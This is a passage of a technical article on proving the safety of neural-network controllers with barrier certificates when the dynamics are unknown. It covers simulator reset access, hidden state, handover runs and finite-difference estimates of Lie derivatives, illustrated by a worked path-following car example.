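# Verifying learned controllers when the environment cannot be reset to arbitrary states

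## What has to be proved, and why it depends on boundary states

A learned controller is a function, usually a neural network trained from data, that takes the current state of a system and returns an action, such as a steering angle or a motor torque. Engineers use these controllers when a system's motion is too nonlinear or uncertain for classical designs. But nobody can tell from a network's weights whether the car it steers will stay on the road. Safety verification is the attempt to prove that the car will stay on the road in every run from every starting state in some set, including runs that nobody has tried.

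The usual tool for such a proof is a barrier function, often called a barrier certificate. It assigns a number to each state, with one sign on the unsafe states and the other on every state the system can reach. If such a function exists, the system is safe (Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues, 2026, *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*).

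Checking a candidate barrier function requires knowing how the system moves at the boundary of the safe region. An engineer who has the equations of motion can calculate this. Without them, the engineer has to bring a simulator or real machine to that boundary and observe how it moves, but nearly all machines and many simulators can start in only a few configurations.

### A car on a path

For example, a car follows a marked path at constant speed. Its state, the list of numbers that determines how it will move next, consists of its sideways distance from the path and the angle between its heading and the path's direction. The controller g maps the state to an action, which is the rate at which the car turns. The dynamics f map the state and action to the state's rate of change.

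Earlier papers have often used this example. *Reasoning about Safety of Learning-Enabled Components in Autonomous Cyber-physical Systems* (Tuncali, Kapinski and colleagues, 2018) used it for an early barrier proof about a neural controller. *Learning Safe Neural Network Controllers with Barrier Certificates* (Zhao, Zeng and colleagues, 2020) trained a steering network and a barrier network together on it.

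Once the designer has fixed the controller, it supplies the action at every moment, and the equation x′ = f(x, u) becomes

x′ = f(x, g(x)),

the closed-loop dynamics. No free input remains, so the starting state settles the whole run. Strictly speaking, this needs the closed loop to be reasonably well behaved, and the usual way to say so is with a Lipschitz constant: a number L such that the function's values at two points never differ by more than L times the distance between the points. Zhao and colleagues assume a local version of this, which ensures that only one run leaves each starting state. The constant also limits how much the motion can change between a state that somebody has observed and a state that nobody has, and most of the methods for black-box systems lean on it for that reason.

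The unsafe set holds the states that the car must never reach. For Zhao and colleagues, these are the states more than 5 units from the path or with a heading error of more than a right angle. The proof must show that no run reaches them if it starts within 1 unit of the path with a heading error of at most π/16 radians. Zhao and colleagues plot 50 simulated runs, but no number of simulations could prove this, because there are infinitely many starting states and each run continues indefinitely. A forward invariant set is a set that no run leaves once inside. If such a set contains all the starting states and none of the unsafe ones, it proves that the car never reaches an unsafe state. For path-following, the set would ideally form a tube around the path, as Qin, Weng and Gao (2022) describe in *Quantifying Safety of Learning-based Self-Driving Control Using Almost-Barrier Functions*.

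### The barrier conditions

A barrier function B marks out the wall of that tube. Given a division of all states into safe and unsafe, Qin and colleagues require:

- B(x) ≥ 0 at every safe state x;
- B(x) < 0 at every unsafe state x;
- ∇B(x) · f(x, g(x)) > 0 at every state x where B(x) = 0.

The states where B equals zero are the boundary states, and ∇B(x) · f(x, g(x)) is the Lie derivative of B. The gradient ∇B gives how fast B changes per unit of movement in each coordinate, and f gives how fast each coordinate is moving. Multiplying them entry by entry and adding the results gives the rate at which B changes as the system moves. So the condition on the Lie derivative means that wherever a run touches the boundary, B is rising and the state is moving back into the region where B is positive.

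A short argument shows that this keeps every run inside. Suppose a run starts with B ≥ 0 and later has B < 0. B changes continuously along the run, so there is a last moment before that later time at which B is zero. B is negative immediately afterwards, so it cannot have been rising at that moment. But the state at that moment is a boundary state, where the Lie derivative is positive, so B must have been rising, and this contradiction rules out such a run. It is therefore enough to prove a claim about the direction of motion along one curve (or, with more than two state variables, one surface) instead of a claim about infinitely many runs of unlimited length.

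Nagumo published the idea in German in 1942, and *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions* (2024) is an English version. Ames, Coogan and colleagues give the theorem in modern notation in *Control Barrier Functions* (2019): if the gradient of B is nonzero everywhere on the boundary, the set where B ≥ 0 is forward invariant exactly when the Lie derivative of B is nonnegative at every boundary state.

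The proviso that the gradient is nonzero at the boundary is necessary. Let the state be a single number x that grows at rate 1, let B(x) = −x³, and let the safe side be x ≤ 0. At the boundary state x = 0 the Lie derivative is −3x² = 0, which satisfies "at least zero", but every run that reaches this state crosses to the unsafe side. The strict inequality that Qin and colleagues use excludes this case, since a zero gradient would make the Lie derivative zero.

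If the motion points outward at even one boundary state of a set, some run escapes from that set. The system may still be safe, because a different set might work. Samari, Abate and colleagues (2026) state in *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems* that a failed search for a certificate permits no conclusion about safety.

Two variants are common. Many papers require the Lie derivative to be at least −γB(x) across the whole safe set, where γ is a positive constant. Qin and colleagues train with this form because it avoids solving B(x) = 0 and is easy to turn into a loss function, but the invariance proof needs the condition only on the boundary. For systems that move in discrete steps, the condition is B(x⁺) ≥ (1 − α)B(x) at every state x in the safe set, where x⁺ is the state after x and α is some constant between 0 and 1. Ahmadi, Singletary and colleagues (2019) note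 in *Safe Policy Synthesis in Multi-Agent POMDPs via Discrete-Time Barrier Functions* that checking only the boundary is not enough for these systems, because a single step can cross it without landing on it.

The sign convention for B varies between papers, so it is easy to misread one paper after reading another. Here B is non-negative on the safe side, as it is in the work of Qin and colleagues and of Ames and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues put the low values on the safe side and so require B to fall at the boundary. Dawson, Gao and Fan (2022) do the same in *Safe Control with Learned Certificates*, and warn that other papers reverse the convention. Multiplying B by −1 converts one convention into the other.

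### The running example

Now give the car some numbers. Let e be its distance from the path in metres, positive to the left, and let b be five times its heading error in radians, a rescaling that makes the two coordinates similar in size. At 10 metres per second and small angles, the distance changes at ten times the heading error, which is 2b. Let the controller turn the car at −0.4e − 0.8b radians per second. Then b changes at five times that rate, and the closed loop is

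e′ = 2b,  b′ = −2e − 4b.

A real neural controller would be messier. This linear formula stands in for one so that a reader can check every number by hand. The candidate barrier function is

B = 1 − (e² + b² + eb).

Its boundary is a tilted ellipse that reaches about 1.15 in each coordinate, so inside it the car is at most about 1.15 metres from the path and its heading is off by at most about 13 degrees. Everything outside counts as unsafe.

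Consider the state (1, 0), with the car one metre to the left of the path and parallel to it. B is 1 − 1 = 0, so this is a boundary state. The gradient of B is (−2e − b, −2b − e), which here is (−2, −1). The motion is (0, −2): at this instant the car is not getting any closer to the path, only turning towards it. The Lie derivative is therefore

(−2)(0) + (−1)(−2) = 2,

which is positive, as required.

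For the other boundary states, multiplying out the same product gives a Lie derivative of 2e² + 4eb + 6b². Its minimum over the whole boundary is about 1.69, near (1.12, −0.30) and its mirror image (−1.12, 0.30). The condition therefore holds with a margin at every boundary state, so no run that starts inside the ellipse ever leaves it.

The eb term in B keeps the Lie derivative positive everywhere on the boundary. Without it, the boundary would be a circle and the Lie derivative would be 8b², which is zero at (1, 0). The disc would still be forward invariant by Nagumo's theorem, so the circle would be enough if the equations were known exactly. But when the Lie derivative has to be estimated, the slightest error at (1, 0) could make the estimate negative. With the eb term, the boundary is an ellipse, and an estimate of the Lie derivative there stays positive as long as its error is less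 than 1.69.

### Without the equations

Suppose now that the verifier does not know these equations. She has the controller, so she can compute its action at any state. She also has B and its gradient, and she knows which states are unsafe, but she does not know f, the car's response to the action. Yu, Žikelić and Henzinger (2024), in *Neural Control and Certificate Repair via Runtime Monitoring*, call this the black-box setting, in which f is unknown and the verifier has only some engine that executes it. They add that, without further assumptions on the dynamics, nobody can guarantee in this setting that a certificate is correct at every state. The conditions on the sign of B are unaffected, since they involve only B. But she cannot compute the Lie derivative at any boundary state, because one of its factors, f(x, g(x)), is unknown.

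Filling in f from recordings of the car driving fails in this example because the recorded states stay well inside the boundary. The rate of change of B, 2e² + 4eb + 6b², is positive at every state except the origin, so B rises throughout every run and not only at the boundary. Suppose the simulator starts the car only parallel to the path and at most 0.3 metres from it. B is then at least 0.91 at the start and never drops below that. Every recorded state has a distance error under 0.35, so the boundary state (1, 0) is more than 0.65 away from all of them. The Lipschitz constant of this closed loop is about 4.83, which allows the motion to change by more than 3 over that gap. The motion at (1, 0) has length 2, so the recordings and the Lipschitz constant together don't determine its direction.

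A car that never comes near boundary states produces no data about them, so more driving does not help. A better controller makes this problem worse because it keeps the car farther away from them.

(There is an escape if the verifier knows that the closed loop is linear. Observed motions at two states in different directions from the origin then fix all four coefficients. Samari and colleagues review methods that exploit structure of this kind, often with a single recorded run. With a neural network steering and real tyres on the road she would have no such knowledge, and the example assumes that she has none.)

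Much of the published work assumes that the equations are known or that the system can be started in any state. Zhao and colleagues had known equations, so they could lay a grid of 256 by 256 states over their whole domain without any simulation. For unknown dynamics, the standard procedure that Samari and colleagues describe is to pick sample states, start the system at each one and record where it ends up. They conclude that this suits simulators more than physical systems. Yu, Farrell and colleagues (2025) make a similar criticism of learned barrier functions in *Estimating Control Barriers from Offline Data*. The typical training method samples the entire state space, and the methods that explore it gradually still need a high-fidelity simulation to learn at arbitrary states.

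Working from existing recordings requires a different assumption. Tabbara and Sibai (2025), in *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Offline Data with Conservatism*, point out that proofs based on Lipschitz constants and coverage need data spread over the whole region where the system will operate. Collecting more data can be expensive, and dangerous when a half-trained safety filter controls the new runs. If the Lipschitz constants are unknown, strong guarantees are generally infeasible, according to *PAC One-Step Safety Certification for Black-Box Discrete-Time Stochastic Systems* (2025), which deals with systems subject to random disturbances.

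Having a simulator does not guarantee free choice of the starting state either. Qin and colleagues assume they can draw samples around the barrier, and one of their three test environments, the racing simulator TORCS, accepts only a small range of initial configurations. They certify an almost-barrier function, which meets the boundary condition on all but a bounded fraction of the boundary.

To prove the full condition for the small car, the verifier has to establish the sign of ∇B(x) · f(x, g(x)) at every state on the ellipse, but she can observe the car's motion only at states where it can start or that it happens to reach.

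## Finding out which states the system can be started in or brought to

Next, the verifier has to find out which states she can put the car in. She can learn some of this from the simulator's manual. She has to find out the rest by experiment, because a simulator can accept a state and display it correctly but still leave the car in a different condition from a car that drove there.

### How much access different systems give

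Some simulators, such as MuJoCo, a physics engine common in robotics research, let the user set any state. The *Simulation* chapter of MuJoCo's documentation describes functions that read the current state as a list of numbers and write a new one. Some verification methods need this much freedom. In *Reachability Analysis for Black-Box Dynamical Systems*, Chilakamarri, Feng and Bansal (2024) compute the states from which no control can prevent a failure. They treat the equations of motion as unknown, but they pick states and controls at random across the state space, simulate each pair for one short step (a thousandth of a second in their bicycle example) and estimate the motion from the change in state. With such a simulator, the verifier of the small car could set the state to (1, 0) and measure the motion there.

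Other simulators let the user save a state that the system has visited and return to it later, but not specify a new one. The Functional Mock-up Interface (FMI), an open standard for passing simulation models between tools, has one function that copies the model's entire internal state and another that restores the copy. The copy includes input values, delay buffers and the solver's working variables as well as the physical state. For some types of model, the user can read or change only part of this directly, so she may be able to restore a copy but not edit it.

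The two functions are optional in FMI, and the user may call them only if the model's canGetAndSetFMUState flag is true. Whoever exports the model may be able to set this flag. For example, MathWorks, which makes the modelling tool Simulink, describes a case in which the user turns on an option called EnableFMUState at export. A verifier who receives a model without the feature should therefore ask for a new export before trying a more complicated workaround.

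The racing simulator TORCS gives less control over the starting state. A configuration file can change a car's distance from the starting line, its slot across the width of the track, its forward speed and its height above the road. But the routine in the source code that places cars on the starting grid always copies the car's heading from the direction of the track, so every car starts with a heading error of zero. For the small car, that would put all permitted starting states on the line b = 0, which meets the ellipse only at (1, 0) and (−1, 0), however far to the side the car may start.

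TORCS is open source, so a programmer could add a heading parameter to the routine and rebuild the simulator. The interface, rather than the physics, often limits which states a simulator can be started in, so an afternoon spent changing the code may save weeks of estimation.

There is no such shortcut with a physical machine. An engineer can place a car by hand at rest, but to get it to 10 metres per second with a heading error of 5 degrees, she has to drive it there. If the machine is already in service, she may have only a single ongoing run that she can't stop, or logs from runs that other people chose.

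### False resets

A reset is false if the system shows the requested state but then moves differently from a system that reached that state on its own. The usual cause is hidden state, a part of the system's condition that affects its motion but that the reset didn't set.

A simulator's state can include many variables. In MuJoCo, it includes position and velocity, the activation levels of some actuators, such as simulated muscles, and a history buffer that stores past control and sensor values to model delays. Plugins may add further variables. The solver also keeps the accelerations from the previous step as its first guess for the next one. If the user copies all of these values from one simulation to another, the next steps of the two are identical. If the user leaves out the solver's first guess, the next step changes imperceptibly, but in many systems small differences grow exponentially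 and the two runs soon diverge.

Tyre temperature and wear are another example of hidden state. According to TORCS's *Changelog*, the developers added a model of them after version 1.3.7. With this model on, a car on its first lap and a car on its twentieth can respond differently to the same steering at the same position and speed. Setting the "tire factor" to 0 switches the model off and removes this hidden state, but any certificate then applies to a car whose tyres never heat up or wear out.

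To see how much damage this can do, suppose that the small car's steering has a motor that takes a moment to reach the turning rate that the controller commands. The verifier sets the car to (1, 0), where the controller commands a turn to the right at 0.4 radians per second. Without any lag, b′ would be −2 and the Lie derivative 2. What she measures now depends on the motor:

- If the reset also stopped the motor, the car isn't turning yet. Then b′ is 0, and so is the Lie derivative.
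- If the motor is still turning the car left at 0.2 radians per second, left over from an earlier run, b′ is 1 and the Lie derivative is −1, an apparent violation.
- If the motor is still turning the car right at 0.8 radians per second, b′ is −4 and the Lie derivative is 4, which is far too reassuring.

None of these is a measurement error, because with a lagging motor, distance and heading no longer determine how the car moves, so B has no single Lie derivative at (1, 0). The verifier has to either add the turning rate to the state or show that the Lie derivative is positive for every turning rate possible there.

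Conversely, a simulator may accept a state that no real system could be in. MuJoCo can put motionless bodies to "sleep" to save computation, and a user can create bodies that are asleep from the start. These can hang in mid-air or sit deep inside another object, and they don't move until something wakes them, so a verifier who measured their motion would get zero. A more common case is a car on a slope. If the verifier changes the car's horizontal position but not its height, its wheels may end up inside the road, and her measurement of the first step will then mostly reflect the force that pushes them out.

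### Testing a reset

The test for a false reset is to return the system to a state it actually visited and check whether it behaves the same way again.

1. Run the controller from a permitted starting state and log the state, the action and the next state at every step.
2. Choose a step from the middle of the run, while the car is turning. At the start of a run the hidden variables still have their default values, so a reset that merely restores the defaults would pass.
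3. Run the simulator somewhere else for a while. Otherwise the hidden variables may still hold the right values by accident.
4. Write the logged state back in, apply the logged action and simulate one step.
5. Compare the result with the logged next state.

In a deterministic simulator, the two should agree to the last digit or close to it, and a larger difference means that the reset did not restore the full state. If the simulator adds random disturbances, individual pairs need not match, so the verifier has to compare many logged steps and look for a systematic difference.

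Even small differences may matter, because the verifier will later divide them by the time step. An error of one millimetre in e over a step of 0.01 seconds becomes an error of 0.1 metres per second in the rate of change of e. On the ellipse, B changes by up to 2 per metre of e, so the Lie derivative could be wrong by up to 0.2, and its smallest value on the boundary is only 1.69.

Comparing one step is also not always enough, because a command waiting in a delay buffer affects the car only when it comes out. Comparing a longer stretch is safer. syssimx's *FMU*, a tutorial for a Python simulation package, does this with a pendulum. The test simulates three seconds, saves the state, simulates three more, restores the saved state and repeats the second stretch. The tutorial exports the same pendulum equations with two solvers. The restore worked with the simple Euler solver. With CVODE, which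 computes each step from several earlier ones, the repeated stretch ended in a fatal error, and the only remedy was to start the model afresh from the pendulum's angle and speed. That is good enough for a pendulum, which has no other physical state, but a car restarted in this way would lose its tyre temperatures.

A false reset that raises no error is worse than the crash because it can go unnoticed. ubi-coro's short guide, *Restoring the MuJoCo State*, suggests a weaker check, which is to read the state back after restoring it and compare the two lists of numbers. This confirms that the numbers were restored, but it can't reveal a false reset caused by a variable that was never on the list.

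Even the full test uses only states that the system has visited, for which the log (if complete) contains every hidden value. If the car has never visited a boundary state, no log contains the steering motor's turning rate for that state, so the verifier has to choose a value and justify it.

### Replaying and branching

When the verifier can't set a state, she may still be able to bring the car to it. The crudest way is to restart from a permitted state and replay a recorded sequence of actions. In a deterministic simulator, the car reaches the same state every time, including the hidden variables, because it has gone through the whole run. She can then apply a different action and see what happens.

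Trying a new action at the end of a run requires simulating the whole run again. If a run lasts 20 seconds and each step is 20 milliseconds, each new action takes 1,000 steps of simulation.

Replay is also fragile because nothing corrects an error along the way. *Simulated Car Racing Championship Competition Software Manual* (Loiacono, Cardamone and Lanzi, 2013) describes a version of TORCS in which the driving program runs separately from the simulator. Every 20 milliseconds of simulated time, the simulator sends its sensor readings and waits 10 milliseconds of real time for an action. If none arrives, it repeats the previous action. So if the computer is briefly busy during a replay, the car can get one wrong action, and the rest of the recording plays out from the wrong state. The verifier should log the states during each replay and discard any run that departs from the original. On a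 physical car, wind, battery charge and the road surface eventually make every replay depart from the original run.

If a simulator can save and restore states, a test can start from a saved state without repeating the simulation that led to it. *Reconciling interoperability with efficient Verification and Validation within open source simulation environments* (Sinisi, Alimguzhin and colleagues, 2021) added FMI's save and restore functions to JModelica, an open-source simulation tool, when only some commercial software had them. Engineers often test many scenarios that begin the same way, and these functions let them simulate the shared beginning once. Across 934 benchmark models, this made testing 22 times faster on average. However, the saved copies take up memory, and a restore may not reproduce the saved state correctly, as with CVODE.

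Both methods return the car only to states it has already visited. The verifier reaches new states by branching. It restores a saved state, applies actions that the tested controller would not have chosen, saves the resulting states and continues from those. Repeating this often enough can expand the set of visited states towards the boundary.

### What theory says about resets to visited states

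Researchers have studied this kind of access theoretically in reinforcement learning, where a program learns a controller by trial and error from rewards. *The Power of Resets in Online Reinforcement Learning* (Mhammedi, Foster and Rakhlin, 2024) is about local simulator access, which lets the learner begin an episode at any state it has already met, as well as at the usual initial states. As a practical success, they cite Go-Explore, a program that used such resets to play the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, which requires systematic exploration, and beat the best programs without resets by a wide margin.

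Their main theorem needs two conditions. The first is low coverability, which roughly means that a single distribution over states and actions gives enough weight to everything that any controller might visit. The coverability constant C measures how far this distribution falls short in the worst case. The second is that the set of candidate functions the learner searches must contain the true value function, which gives the best total reward still obtainable from each state and action. Under these conditions, an algorithm called SimGolf finds a controller whose expected reward is within ε of the best possible, in a number of episodes that grows only polynomially in C and 1/ε. The best earlier guarantees without resets required a much stronger condition on the set of candidates.

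Resets let a learner return to the same state, repeat an action many times and average the results. This helps it judge a candidate value function, which requires comparing the function's value at one state with the average of its values at the possible next states. Without resets, a learner in a large state space sees only one next state before it moves on, and a squared error computed from one random sample is biased.

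SimGolf requires too much computation to be practical. Mhammedi and colleagues also give an efficient algorithm, RVFS, but it needs a stricter form of coverability and further assumptions about the value functions.

Being able to restore the same state many times is useful to the verifier because she can average the motion if random disturbances affect her simulator. The theorems are less useful to her because they are about expected reward. A controller can come close to the best expected reward and still fail in a few rare states, whereas a barrier function's conditions have to hold at every boundary state. Coverability also counts only the states that some controller can reach from the initial states, and in some systems no controller can reach part of the boundary.

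### Handing over near the boundary

The tested controller steers away from the boundary, so a person or another system has to drive the car there. In the handover method, a second controller drives the car towards the boundary, then the tested controller takes over and the verifier records what it does.

For example, the small car can start at (0.3, 0), the permitted start farthest to the left. The second controller turns it left at 0.2 radians per second for 0.66 seconds, then right at the same rate for another 0.66 seconds. The car is then parallel to the path and 1.18 metres from it, outside the ellipse. The tested controller takes over and turns the car back, and 0.18 seconds later the car crosses the boundary at about (1.12, −0.30), where the Lie derivative has its minimum of 1.69.

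Collecting data at this state on the safe set's boundary requires first driving the car outside the set. Anywhere inside the ellipse, a car more than 1 metre to the left of the path is pointing back towards the path, so it is getting closer. To get beyond 1 metre, it would have to point away from the path, and every state in which it does so at that distance is outside the ellipse. The same is true on the right, so no steering can bring the car from the permitted starts to the parts of the boundary more than 1 metre from the path without first leaving the safe set. These parts make up about 30% of the boundary's length and include both states with the smallest Lie derivative.

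(A verifier who is willing to use some geometry can avoid the problem. If she knows that the distance grows only while the car points away from the path, she can cut off both ends of the ellipse at 1 metre and needs no data from there. But this stops being true once the tyres slip sideways.)

Only the data recorded after the handover describe the tested closed loop. On its way out, the car crosses the boundary at about (0.60, 0.55) while the second controller is steering. The Lie derivative computed from the recorded motion there is −3.6, but with the tested controller g it would be 3.9. The barrier condition is about f(x, g(x)), the motion under g, so the verifier would reject a good barrier function if she mixed data from before and after the handover. If the second controller steered back more sharply than the tested one, she might instead accept a bad barrier function. The earlier recordings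 are still useful for fitting a model of how the car responds to actions, provided that she logged the actions.

If she can save and restore states, she can save the state at (0.60, 0.55) on the outward trip, restore it later and apply the tested controller's action for one step. This gives her the Lie derivative under that controller without a separate run.

Hidden state complicates the handover. If the steering motor lags, the car keeps turning at the second controller's rate for a moment after the switch, so neither controller fully determines the first few steps. A similar problem arises if the tested controller has a memory of past inputs, but the verifier can let it process the sensor readings during the approach without acting on its output. To deal with the motor lag, she has to switch controllers farther from the boundary, so that the motor settles before the car gets there.

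The figure of 0.66 seconds came from the equations, which the verifier doesn't have, so she has to search for a suitable approach by trial. Methods from software testing can help. Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi (2017), in *An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems*, look for input signals and permitted starting states that make a black-box model violate a requirement. They begin with constant signals and gradually allow more complicated ones. After each simulation they update a statistical model (a Gaussian process) that predicts how close an untried signal would come to a violation, and they favour signals that look likely to cause one.

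The core of Silvetti and colleagues' algorithm searches for inputs that bring a measured quantity into a chosen interval. They were looking for failures and had no second controller to hand over to, but the same search should find approaches that end slightly outside the boundary if the quantity is the value of B at handover and the interval lies just below zero. Each trial requires a complete run. Since B always rises under the tested controller, each run after a handover crosses the small car's boundary exactly once, so collecting a hundred separate crossings requires a hundred handovers.

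### Handover on hardware

Driving the car to 1.18 metres is harmless in a simulator, but on a real road it means deliberately entering the states that the proof is supposed to rule out, where there may be a kerb or a ditch.

An empty test ground helps if the unsafe region is only painted on and the surface matches the real road. Driving more slowly does not help much, because it changes the dynamics. At 5 metres per second, the small car's distance from the path would change at a rate of b instead of 2b, so the data would describe a different closed loop. A safety driver can protect the car, but she will intervene mainly when the tested controller is doing badly. Those runs end early, so the worst boundary states are the most likely to be missing from the data. The verifier should count each intervention as a possible violation rather than as missing data.

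She can also aim for a smaller safe set, bounded by the states where B equals 0.5. This boundary is an ellipse of the same shape that reaches 0.82 metres instead of 1.15, and it still contains all the permitted starts. The car again has to leave the smaller ellipse to collect data at its farthest points, but it only needs to go to about 0.84 metres, where B is still 0.3, so the whole trip can stay inside the original ellipse. If the condition holds on the smaller boundary, it proves that the car stays within 0.82 metres of the path, but only for runs that start inside the smaller ellipse.

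This works only if the engineers have some reason to think that the region between the two ellipses is harmless, and the tests haven't yet given them one. They usually rely on spare physical room, or gradually widen the explored region using a learned model. Testing also wears the machine. After a few hundred runs with hard steering, the tyres are more worn than they were in the first recordings, so the verifier should repeat some of the early runs to check whether the car still behaves the same way.

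## Estimating the dynamics with one simulated step

In a simulator that accepts any state, the verifier can put the car directly on the boundary at (1, 0), simulate one step and see where it goes.

1. Set the system to a state a, including any hidden variables.
2. Give a to the controller and apply the action g(a) that it returns.
3. Simulate for a short time Δt and read off the new state s′.
4. Divide the change by the time: (s′ − a)/Δt.

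The result is an estimate of f(a, g(a)), the motion at a. The verifier can compute the gradient of B exactly, and multiplying it by this estimate gives an estimate of the Lie derivative. A simpler estimate is (B(s′) − B(a))/Δt, which uses only the values of B. Qin and colleagues use this form when training a barrier function, and Yu and colleagues use it to monitor a running system.

For the small car at (1, 0), the true Lie derivative of B is 2. After 0.05 seconds the car is at (0.9953, −0.0905) and B has risen from 0 to 0.0912, so the estimate is 0.0912/0.05, or about 1.82. With a step of 0.01 seconds, the estimate is 1.96.

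The longer route looks better here only by luck. Dividing the change in state by 0.05 gives (−0.094, −1.81), and the dot product of this with the gradient (−2, −1) is 2.00. At (1.12, −0.30), where the true value is 1.69, the longer route gives 1.72 and the shorter one gives 1.63. An estimate that is too high is more dangerous than one that is too low, because it could hide a violation.

For this car, the shorter route gives an estimate that is too low at every boundary state, because it gives the average rate at which B rises during the step, and B rises more slowly as the car returns to the path. In another system, B might rise faster as the step progresses, and the estimate would then be too high.

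Some simulators make the division unnecessary. MuJoCo's mj_forward function computes the rate of change of the state without advancing time. FMI's Model Exchange interface exposes the model's differential equation to an outside solver, which sets the states itself. A verifier with either of these can get f directly, without time-step error, so she should look for such a function first.

Subtracting states, when it can't be avoided, requires knowing what the numbers represent. MuJoCo stores three-dimensional orientations as quaternions, which use four numbers to describe a rotation, so subtracting one from another and dividing by the time step does not give a rotation speed. The simulator has a separate function for calculating it.

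### The error from the time step

Let φ(t) be the value of B after the car has moved for a time t. A Taylor expansion gives

φ(Δt) = φ(0) + φ′(0)Δt + ½φ″(0)Δt² + …

Here φ′(0) is the Lie derivative. Subtracting φ(0) and dividing by Δt leaves

(φ(Δt) − φ(0))/Δt = φ′(0) + ½φ″(0)Δt + …

So the error is roughly proportional to the time step. At (1, 0) the second derivative φ″ is −8, and the formula predicts estimates of 2 − 4Δt, which is 1.80 for the longer step and 1.96 for the shorter one. (The remaining 0.02 in the first case comes from the higher-order terms.)

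Without the equations, the verifier can't calculate φ″, but she can see its effect by halving the step. With Δt = 0.025, the estimate rises from 1.82 to 1.91. If the error is proportional to Δt, halving the step removes half of it, so the remaining error is about as large as this increase. Adding the increase again gives 1.99.

This correction is a good guess but not a bound. Yu and colleagues give a bound on the error of the shorter route:

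½ Δt · M · (G·L + M·H).

M is the maximum speed of the state, G is the maximum length of the gradient of B, L is the Lipschitz constant of the closed loop, and H is the Lipschitz constant of that gradient. For the small car inside its ellipse, these are about 4.50, 2.45, 4.83 and 3, which makes the bound about 57Δt. For a step of 0.05 seconds the bound is 2.85, so an estimate of 1.82 does not establish the sign of the Lie derivative. For a step of 0.01 seconds it is 0.57, so an estimate of 1.96 guarantees that the Lie derivative at (1, 0) is at least 1.39.

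The bound is pessimistic because it combines the worst speed with the worst gradient, even if they occur at different states. The actual errors at (1, 0) were 0.18 and 0.04. The bound also depends on M and L, which the verifier has to assume or estimate because they describe the unknown dynamics. She can get G and H from the barrier function.

Yu and colleagues' bound applies to the Lie derivative at the start of the step. Rickard, Abate and Margellos (2025), in *Continuous-time Data-driven Barrier Certificate Synthesis*, work with whole recorded runs and need the condition to hold at every moment between two samples. Their safety margin has the same form but is twice as large.

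The method can be very accurate in a smooth simulator. Chilakamarri and colleagues used one-step estimates to compute a value function for their simulated bicycle. This function measures how far the bicycle can stay from an obstacle under the best control. With one-millisecond steps, one version of their method had a mean squared error of 10⁻¹² compared with the same calculation from the true equations.

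### Why a very small step can be worse

The obvious remedy is to make Δt very small. In a simulator that returns numbers at full precision, this works until rounding errors dominate. But many simulators add sensor noise, log rounded numbers or stop an internal solver early. MuJoCo's contact solver, for example, often stops before it has fully converged, so its result depends slightly on its initial guess.

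Suppose that each reading of B can be wrong by up to ε. The difference between two readings can then be wrong by 2ε, and dividing by Δt turns this into an error of 2ε/Δt. Shi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Finite-Difference Interval Estimation for Noisy Derivative-Free Optimization*, add this to the time-step error and get a total of at most about

½|φ″|Δt + 2ε/Δt.

The first term shrinks with the step and the second grows. The total is smallest when they are equal, at Δt = 2√(ε/|φ″|).

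For the small car at (1, 0), let ε be 0.001, which corresponds to an error of about half a millimetre in the car's distance from the path.

| Δt (seconds) | Time-step error | Noise error | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.24 |
| 0.022 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 0.001 | 0.004 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

With the smallest step, the possible error is as large as the Lie derivative. At this noise level, no step size brings the total possible error below 0.18. That is small enough here, because the smallest Lie derivative on the boundary is 1.69, but it would be too large for a barrier function with a margin of 0.1.

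The best step depends on φ″, which the verifier doesn't know. Shi and colleagues avoid estimating it separately. They compute the ratio

|φ(4Δt) − 4φ(Δt) + 3φ(0)| / 8ε,

in which the slope cancels and only curvature and noise remain. If the ratio is below 1.5, noise dominates and the step is too small. If it is above 6, the step is too large. The search multiplies or divides the step by four until it has bracketed a suitable value, then bisects. For the small car it would start at 0.037 seconds, where the ratio is about 5 apart from noise, so it would normally stop there at once. The total error at that step is at most about 0.20, close to the best possible. The verifier does need to know ε, but she can estimate it by repeating the same step several times if the noise is random, or from the number of digits in the log if it is rounding.

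### Estimating the Jacobian

One simulated step gives the motion at one state, but the barrier condition has to hold along the whole boundary. Checking it at states that were not simulated requires information about how quickly the motion changes with the state. The Jacobian is the matrix of partial derivatives that gives these rates. Its entry in row j and column i is the rate at which the j-th component of the motion changes as the i-th coordinate of the state increases.

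Someone who has measured the motion at a can estimate its Jacobian there with n more single steps, where n is the number of dimensions. For each coordinate, she moves the starting state from a by a distance δ along that coordinate, measures the motion again, subtracts the motion at a and divides by δ. Each extra step gives an estimate of one whole column.

For the small car that means three steps in total. With Δt = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, she starts at (1, 0), (1.05, 0) and (1, 0.05). The estimates come out close to the true values:

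| Partial derivative | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| of e′ with respect to e | −0.02 | 0 |
| of e′ with respect to b | 1.96 | 2 |
| of b′ with respect to e | −1.96 | −2 |
| of b′ with respect to b | −3.94 | −4 |

The small differences come only from the time step. The size of δ doesn't matter here because the car's equations are linear. In a nonlinear system, choosing δ involves the same compromise as choosing Δt. If δ is too large, the Jacobian changes over that distance, and if it is too small, dividing by δ magnifies noise that dividing by Δt has already magnified.

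Reusing results between states can reduce the computation needed to sample around a point. In MuJoCo, if two states differ only in velocity, the second calculation can reuse everything that depends on position alone, such as collision detection. According to the documentation, this kind of reuse can make the sampling about twice as fast.

### Checking a grid cell

Qin and colleagues use the Jacobian to check a small box of states at once. They lay a grid over the region around the boundary and calculate a lower and an upper bound on B over each cell. If the lower bound is negative and the upper bound is positive, the boundary, where B = 0, may pass through the cell, so they require a positive Lie derivative at every state in it. This is stricter than the barrier condition, but it means they don't have to locate the boundary exactly.

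Next they bound the gradient of B over the cell using interval propagation, which needs no simulation. Their barrier function B is a neural network with one hidden layer of 256 units, each of which applies tanh to a weighted sum of the state's coordinates. Each partial derivative of B is a weighted sum of the units' slopes. The cell limits the coordinates and therefore each unit's input, which limits its slope because the slope of tanh is 1 at zero and falls towards 0 on both sides. Adding up the extreme slopes with their weights gives a range for each partial derivative.

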